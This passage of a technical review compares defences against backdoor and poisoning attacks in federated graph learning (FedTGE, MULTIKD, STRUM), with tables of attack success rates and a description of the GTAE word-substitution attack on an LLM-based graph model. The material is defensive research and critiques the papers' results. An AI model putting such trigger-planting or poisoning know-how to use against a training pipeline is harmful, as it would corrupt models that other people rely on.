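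After normal training, each client adjusts its model to give low energy to its real nodes and high energy to copies with randomly altered links and features. It then sends the server its model and its nodes' energies. The server groups clients with similar energies, excludes the group with unusually high energies, and gives more weight to clients whose energies are low and similar to those of many other clients. A Byzantine client could invent its energies instead of reporting them correctly, as a poisoned client would.

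Wan and colleagues ran tests with 10%, 30% and 50% of clients malicious. Their plots are for ten clients, so the 10% tests probably had one attacker. The attacker used random four-node triggers. The table gives success rates (%), converted from the failure rates they report. "Community" means they divided the graph with Louvain, which keeps closely linked nodes together, much as METIS does.

| Graph | Split | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FedTGE |
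|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 55.2 | 63.2 | 44.0 | 16.0 |
| PubMed | Random | 92.8 | 93.4 | 73.1 | 53.8 |
| Coauthor-CS | Random | 81.4 | 82.6 | 66.3 | 59.6 |
| Coauthor-Physics | Random | 81.2 | 75.7 | 54.4 | 42.9 |
| Amazon-Photo | Random | 82.1 | 80.3 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| Cora | Community | 59.3 | 55.2 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| PubMed | Community | 77.8 | 79.5 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Coauthor-CS | Community | 64.7 | 61.6 | 30.5 | 22.6 |
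| Coauthor-Physics | Community | 53.1 | 49.8 | 38.0 | 30.3 |
| Amazon-Photo | Community | 29.2 | 32.4 | 27.3 | 19.7 |

The trimmed mean made almost no difference to the attack's average success rate, which was 79% with random splits and 56% with community splits, compared with 79% and 57% under the plain mean. A client that labels most of its nodes correctly and adds a trigger to a few probably sends an update that looks mostly normal, so the trimmed mean has little to remove. This discouraging result is the best available evidence on whether a standard robust aggregator stops a single backdoor attacker in node classification.

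FedTGE did better than FLTrust in all ten rows and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.9 points compared with the plain mean. It still left attack success rates above 40% in three of the five random splits. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can't remove poison already in the model.

The success rates were measured on the malicious client's own test nodes, so they don't directly show how well the backdoor would work on an honest client's nodes. The tables also contain slips, such as identical figures for the RSA defence on Cora and Amazon-Photo, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

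Wan and colleagues also tried three other trigger designs with 30% malicious clients. On PubMed, two of them succeeded only 14% and 18% of the time even without a defence, while the third, GTA, succeeded 88% of the time under the plain mean and 45% under FedTGE.

### Cleaning the averaged model

In *MULTIKD* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to remove a backdoor from the averaged model, which FedTGE doesn't do. The server needs a small set of clean, labelled graphs. It runs them through every client's model and records how strongly each layer responds to each node. It then trains the averaged model to reproduce these patterns and the similarities between layers, while also predicting the correct labels. The idea is that backdoored models behave normally on clean graphs, so the averaged model can learn the task from their responses without learning the trigger.

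They also tested the earlier defences. The table gives Opt-GDBA's success rate (%) under each.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | FoolsGold | Subgraph vote | FedTGE | MULTIKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 82.3 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 0.5 |
| NCI1 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 86.2 | 74.0 | 23.7 | 0.1 |
| DD | 78.5 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 6.8 |
| AIDS | 44.6 | 43.2 | 50.3 | 37.2 | 17.0 | 1.1 |

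The subgraph vote did far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' own tests, where it stopped every trigger. FedTGE's weaker results are less surprising, since Wan and colleagues designed it for node classification.

Across this attack and three others (random subgraphs, UGBA, and triggers based on common graph patterns), the highest attack success rate against MULTIKD was 8.6%, slightly above the 8% limit stated in the abstract. Clean accuracy was at most 3.7 points lower than without a defence, and often higher.

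Some attack success rates look almost too low. On NCI1, the model misclassified 31% of clean graphs but put only 0.1% of triggered graphs in the target class. Either the test counted only graphs that the model had classified correctly before, or the cleaning made the model less likely to predict the target class for any graph.

MULTIKD would need changes to work in a cluster. DistDGL's workers all have the same model after every step, so the server would have no separate models to learn from unless each worker first trained alone for a while. The operator would also have to find clean nodes in a connected graph, a problem that doesn't arise with separate molecules.

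### Attacks on graphs with text

*Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies graphs whose nodes have written descriptions, which a language model reads together with the graph structure. Its attack, GTAE, changes links around test nodes and then replaces words in the descriptions with near-synonyms. The attack aims to lower overall accuracy and doesn't poison training. The paper's "attack success rate" is the number of accuracy points lost, so it isn't comparable with the backdoor figures.

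With five clients and a model called LLaGA, the GTAE attack lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 57.3% on Cora and from 86.2% to 48.6% on PubMed. The paper's defence, STRUM, has clients train on altered node representations and reworded descriptions. The server then gives more weight to clients whose predictions change little when the inputs are altered. With STRUM, accuracy under attack was 81.5% on Cora and 84.5% on PubMed. The paper's text gives 93.14% for PubMed, which is probably a mistake because it is higher than the accuracy without an attack. The main results don't include STRUM's accuracy without an attack, so it is unknown how much STRUM lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

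The weighting is the only part that could limit a poisoned worker's influence on training, but it rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct. A client whose model gave every node the same wrong label would get a perfect score.
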